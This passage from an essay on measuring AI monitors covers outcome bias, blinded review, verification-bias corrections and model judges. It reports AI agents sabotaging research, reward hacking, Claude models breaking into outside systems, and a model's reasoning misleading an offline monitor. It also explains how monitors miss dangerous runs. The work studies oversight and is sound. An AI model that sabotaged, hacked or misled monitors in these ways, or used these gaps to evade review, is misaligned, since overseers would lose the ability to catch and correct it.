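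A test can contain far more sabotage than ordinary work. In the sabotage study, more than half of the records were sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of real research were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, only 1.6 percent of flagged audits would involve sabotage. The error rates might change, since the honest records all came from one researcher working on ten chosen questions. OpenAI tests its internal monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic, where the false alarms arise.

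## Having people and models judge the alarms

Someone who reads a run to decide whether an alarm was correct can misjudge it. For example, a reviewer who knows that a backup restored a deleted directory may take the deletion less seriously. A company that reviews only the runs that raised alarms also learns nothing about the dangerous runs its monitor missed.

### How knowing the result changes the verdict

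*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, although 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated this decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died. Outcomes can be fair evidence when a judge knows less than the decision-maker did, but these students had all the relevant information the doctor had. Those who were asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count, yet it affected their ratings.

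People also tend to treat near misses as successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which people rated a manager who had made some questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third ran into trouble but survived by luck. The decisions were the same in all three, but people rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a Mars rover. Reviewers who have seen backups restore a hundred deleted directories could similarly start to see deletion as routine.

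This bias would lower some monitors' precision more than others', bringing back part of the distortion that the danger label was meant to remove. Suppose reviewers who know the outcome call a quarter of near misses safe. Monitor A's 400 alarms include 144 near misses, so its danger precision falls from 40 to 31 percent. Only two of Monitor B's 30 alarms are near misses, so its precision barely changes.

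### Hiding the result and the score

To keep a run's outcome from swaying reviewers, someone who won't judge the run can cut the record just after its most consequential action. The cut removes later complaints and repairs, but earlier tool outputs have to stay. The person making the cut shouldn't know which runs raised an alarm, because the place where a record stops could then reveal the alarm to reviewers.

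Reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's score either. Suppose seeing an alarm leads them to judge a tenth of A's 240 false alarms correct, and seeing no alarm leads them to judge half of the 40 dangerous runs A missed safe. A's measured precision then rises from 40 to 46 percent and its measured recall from 80 to 90 percent, although A hasn't changed. To prevent this, the company can put flagged and unflagged runs in one queue in random order.

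The company should also settle on written criteria for danger before anyone reads a run. If the criteria prove unclear, it can revise them, but it then has to relabel the runs already judged.

Reviewers can still learn the outcome once their verdict is locked. The number of verdicts they then want to change gives the company a rough measure of how much knowing the outcomes would have influenced them.

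A rubric can also tell reviewers to ignore the outcome. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small AI models rate an agent's office work for suspicion from 0 to 10. They told the models that broad exploration of accessible information was acceptable, but that acting beyond the user's request was a concern "regardless of whether harm materialized". The agent had a hidden malicious task in 25 of the 50 runs. In the other 25, only 11 of 450 ratings were 5, and none were higher. Counting overreach without harm therefore needn't produce many false alarms, although 25 harmless runs are a small test.

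The researchers didn't try the same instructions without this clause, so its effect is unknown. The models also read each run to the end. Baron and Hershey's students believed that outcomes shouldn't count, but outcomes still influenced them, so it is safer to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome and also hide it from them.

### What the false-alarm study counted as false

Yan and colleagues reported a share of false alarms between 39.4 and 57.9 percent. That range would mean little if their labels depended on luck, because some of those alarms might then have been near misses. The table gives their counts, including those from a larger test on a third dataset.

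| Dataset | Monitor | Alarms | Alarms on safe runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 54% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 58% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG | 2,427 | 213 | 9% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian | 1,627 | 425 | 26% |

Neither dataset behind the headline range uses outcome labels. *ATBench* labels a run unsafe if the agent takes unsafe actions, and safe if the agent refuses a malicious instruction. For the other dataset, *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took runs that AI models had completed correctly, used a program to insert a flaw at one step, and cut the record there. In one type of flaw, for example, the agent passes a secret key to a weather tool that doesn't need it. The label comes from how the researchers built the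 run, and there is no outcome for a reviewer to see.

The 239 alarms on safe runs in these two datasets are therefore false by a standard much closer to danger than to harm. Outcome labels could only have raised the share of false alarms, because near misses would have counted as false alarms too. A strict danger label might also raise it. TraceSafe's flaws include missing descriptions of data types, and ATBench counts wasteful work as unsafe, so some of the 271 alarms that Yan and colleagues counted as correct might fall below a company's limit for danger.

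ATBench has 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe ones, so a monitor that flagged runs at random would raise about half its alarms on safe runs. If the alarms that Yan and colleagues examined came from a similar mix, the two monitors they tested on ATBench may have been no better than chance.

The share of false alarms would be far higher on real traffic. On all of ATBench, a version of AgentDoG caught 89 percent of unsafe runs, and 59 percent of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged about 61 percent of safe runs. At those rates, in a month with 200 dangerous runs among 100,000, it would raise roughly 60,000 alarms, and about one in 340 would be correct. The headline range comes from a few small monitors on artificial test sets, so a company can't use it to predict its own share of false alarms.

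### When reviewers read only the alarms

A medical test can look better than it is if doctors check mainly its positive results, a problem called verification bias. Suppose patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, while most of those with a negative scan go home. Few of the missed cancers come to light, so the scan seems to catch nearly all cancers.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It estimates the share of true cases separately among positive and negative results, then scales each share up to the size of its group. For a monitor,

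recall = (*A* × *d*₁) / (*A* × *d*₁ + *U* × *d*₀),

where *A* is the number of alarms, *U* is the number of unflagged runs, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ are the shares of dangerous runs that reviewers find in each group.

In its month of 100,000 runs, Monitor A raised 400 alarms. Reviewers read all of them and find 160 dangerous runs. They also read 2,000 of the 99,600 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find one dangerous run. At that rate, A missed about 50 dangerous runs among all the unflagged ones, so its estimated recall is 160 out of about 210, or 76 percent. If the company pooled the results without this correction, it would count 160 of 161 known dangerous runs as caught and put recall at 99 percent.

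The estimate is close to the true recall of 80 percent, partly by luck. Finding one missed run in a sample of 2,000 gives an exact 95 percent interval of about 1 to 277 missed runs for the whole month, so A's recall could be from 37 to 99 percent. With 40 missed runs in the traffic, 45 percent of such samples would contain none. At ten minutes per run, reading the sample takes 333 hours, five times as long as reading the alarms.

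The correction also requires that, among runs with the same alarm status, dangerous runs are as likely to be reviewed as safe ones. Suppose reviewers read 100 unflagged runs that users had complained about and find five dangerous ones. Applying that rate to all unflagged traffic would give an estimate of 4,980 missed dangerous runs. The company should treat runs with complaints as a separate group and sample the rest at random.

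Published checks of AI judges can confuse precision with recall. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether agents operating a computer had done something harmful during ordinary tasks. Three researchers then upheld 79.5 percent of the harmful verdicts they checked and 98 percent of a sample of 50 harmless ones. Jones and colleagues call these figures the true positive and true negative rates. But the researchers started from the judge's verdicts, so the first figure is closer to precision than to recall.

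Recall depends on how many runs the judge flagged. If it flagged half of all runs, those figures would imply a recall of about 98 percent. If it flagged 5 percent, recall would be about 68 percent, because the 2 percent error rate would apply to a much larger group of unflagged runs. That error rate is uncertain, since one mistake in 50 is consistent with a rate from 0.4 to 10 percent.

### Choosing which unflagged runs to read

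A company can do better than a simple random sample if its monitor gives every run a score. Suppose 30 of the 40 dangerous runs that A missed are among the 1,000 runs that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read all 1,000, plus another 1,000 chosen at random from the remaining 98,600.

They now find 30 missed runs instead of about one, for the same amount of reading. The company knows for certain that recall can't be above 84 percent, whereas the simple sample only ruled out recall above 99 percent. The standard error of the estimated number of missed runs falls from about 45 to 31.

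Oversampling high-scoring runs helps reviewers find misses, but it doesn't improve the lower end of the recall range because it does little to rule out misses among low-scoring runs. If reviewers find nothing in the low-scoring sample, as they usually would, the 98,600 low-scoring runs could still contain up to about 360 dangerous ones, and recall could be as low as 29 percent.

It also works only if the scores help distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. When Yan and colleagues used the monitors' own scores to separate correct alarms from false ones, the average AUC was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On Agent-SafetyBench, it was 0.49. Those figures cover only runs above the threshold, and scores might separate runs better below it. A company can check by comparing the danger rate in its high-scoring and low-scoring samples.

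### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem when it looked for cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems during tests. For its July 2026 report, it had about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations to search and little time, so it relied on an AI agent. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident in it.

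No correction for verification bias would have revealed this gap, because the formula uses the number of unflagged runs, and these transcripts were not counted.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

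This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but about 472 million transcripts got no review beyond the initial scan. Random sampling would help little, because even if reviewers read a million of them and found nothing, the rest could still contain about 1,400 incidents. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that an agent that attacks an outside system will almost always leave an address in the record. That seems plausible, and Anthropic could test it by planting transcripts of simulated break-ins.

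Finding the four known incidents again is a weaker check, because four out of four is consistent with a true recall as low as 51 percent, and because Anthropic knew about all four before it widened the search.

### When reviewers disagree

If two reviewers often disagree about whether a run is dangerous, at least one of them is often wrong. But the percentage of runs they agree on can be high just because nearly all runs are obviously safe. Suppose two people each read the same 1,000 runs and each call 20 dangerous, but they choose the same run only 10 times. They agree on 98 percent of all runs, but on only a third of the 30 runs that either of them called dangerous.

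Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each called a random 2 percent of runs dangerous would agree 96.1 percent of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore 0.49 here. The company should report kappa or, more simply, how often reviewers agreed on the runs that at least one of them called dangerous.

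Agreement with existing labels can be hard to interpret. For *ATBench*, two reviewers checked the existing safe-or-unsafe label on each of 1,000 runs, with a third to settle disputes, and they changed only five. This suggests that the labels were mostly right, but people may also be slow to overturn a label they have already seen.

In a separate test, three people independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. Their answers matched the final label 85 percent of the time for the source of the risk and for the kind of harm, but only 67 percent for what the agent had done wrong. The test included only unsafe runs, so it doesn't measure how often people would agree on whether a run was unsafe, which matters most for scoring a monitor.

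Disagreements can also show where the criteria are unclear. If reviewers keep disagreeing over deletions of unchecked databases, they may have different estimates of how often such databases are in use, which the company can settle with data. If they disagree about whether an hour of lost work is a harm, someone has to decide. A company can also score its monitor under each reviewer's labels. If monitor A's precision is 35 percent by one reviewer's labels and 45 percent by another's, the reported uncertainty should include that gap.

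### Models as judges

People can't read 100,000 runs a month, so companies will want models to do much of the judging. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies a test without doing the intended task. With the same prompt and threshold, they wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 percent of clean responses, depending on the model.

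Most of these judges were also weaker on the kind of record that agent monitors read. The four strongest of the five models tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long, tool-using runs than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in tasks, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. A company should still check its judge on its own agents' runs instead of relying on an overall score.

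Even the lowest of those error rates is too high to treat a model's judgments of unflagged runs as final. A judge that wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the safe runs that A passed would flag about 2,190 of them. If it also caught 30 of the 40 dangerous runs that A passed, and the company treated all its judgments as correct, A's recall would appear to be 7 percent. The same judge would be useful as a filter, because people could read the 2,220 runs it flagged and find 30 dangerous ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about one.

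Human checks can change the result substantially. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Opus on 30 tasks that had produced severe harm with a weaker model. The automatic judge flagged harmful behaviour in 93 percent of cases, and the researchers confirmed it in 57 percent.

Model judges may also make the same mistakes as the monitor, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose a judge calls 20 of A's 40 missed runs safe because it misreads them as A did. If it makes no other errors, A's recall appears to be 89 percent instead of 80. A judge from a different developer may share fewer of the monitor's mistakes.

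An agent's account of its actions can mislead people, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Reviewers could guard against this by judging the actions before they see the agent's reasoning, then reading the reasoning and recording whether it changes their verdict.

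Models may judge runs more accurately if they discuss them. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three models from different developers rate each run separately, discuss it in short messages and agree on a score. On 19 of the 25 runs with a hidden malicious task, the agreed score was more accurate than the average of the separate ratings. When the researchers used three copies of one model on two other tasks, counting disks in a jar and judging research papers, discussion did not significantly improve the results.

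Discussion makes the judges' later agreement meaningless, though. When the models rated the malicious runs again in private, 417 of 447 ratings repeated the group's score. A company that uses discussion should therefore record the judges' first ratings and calculate agreement from those.
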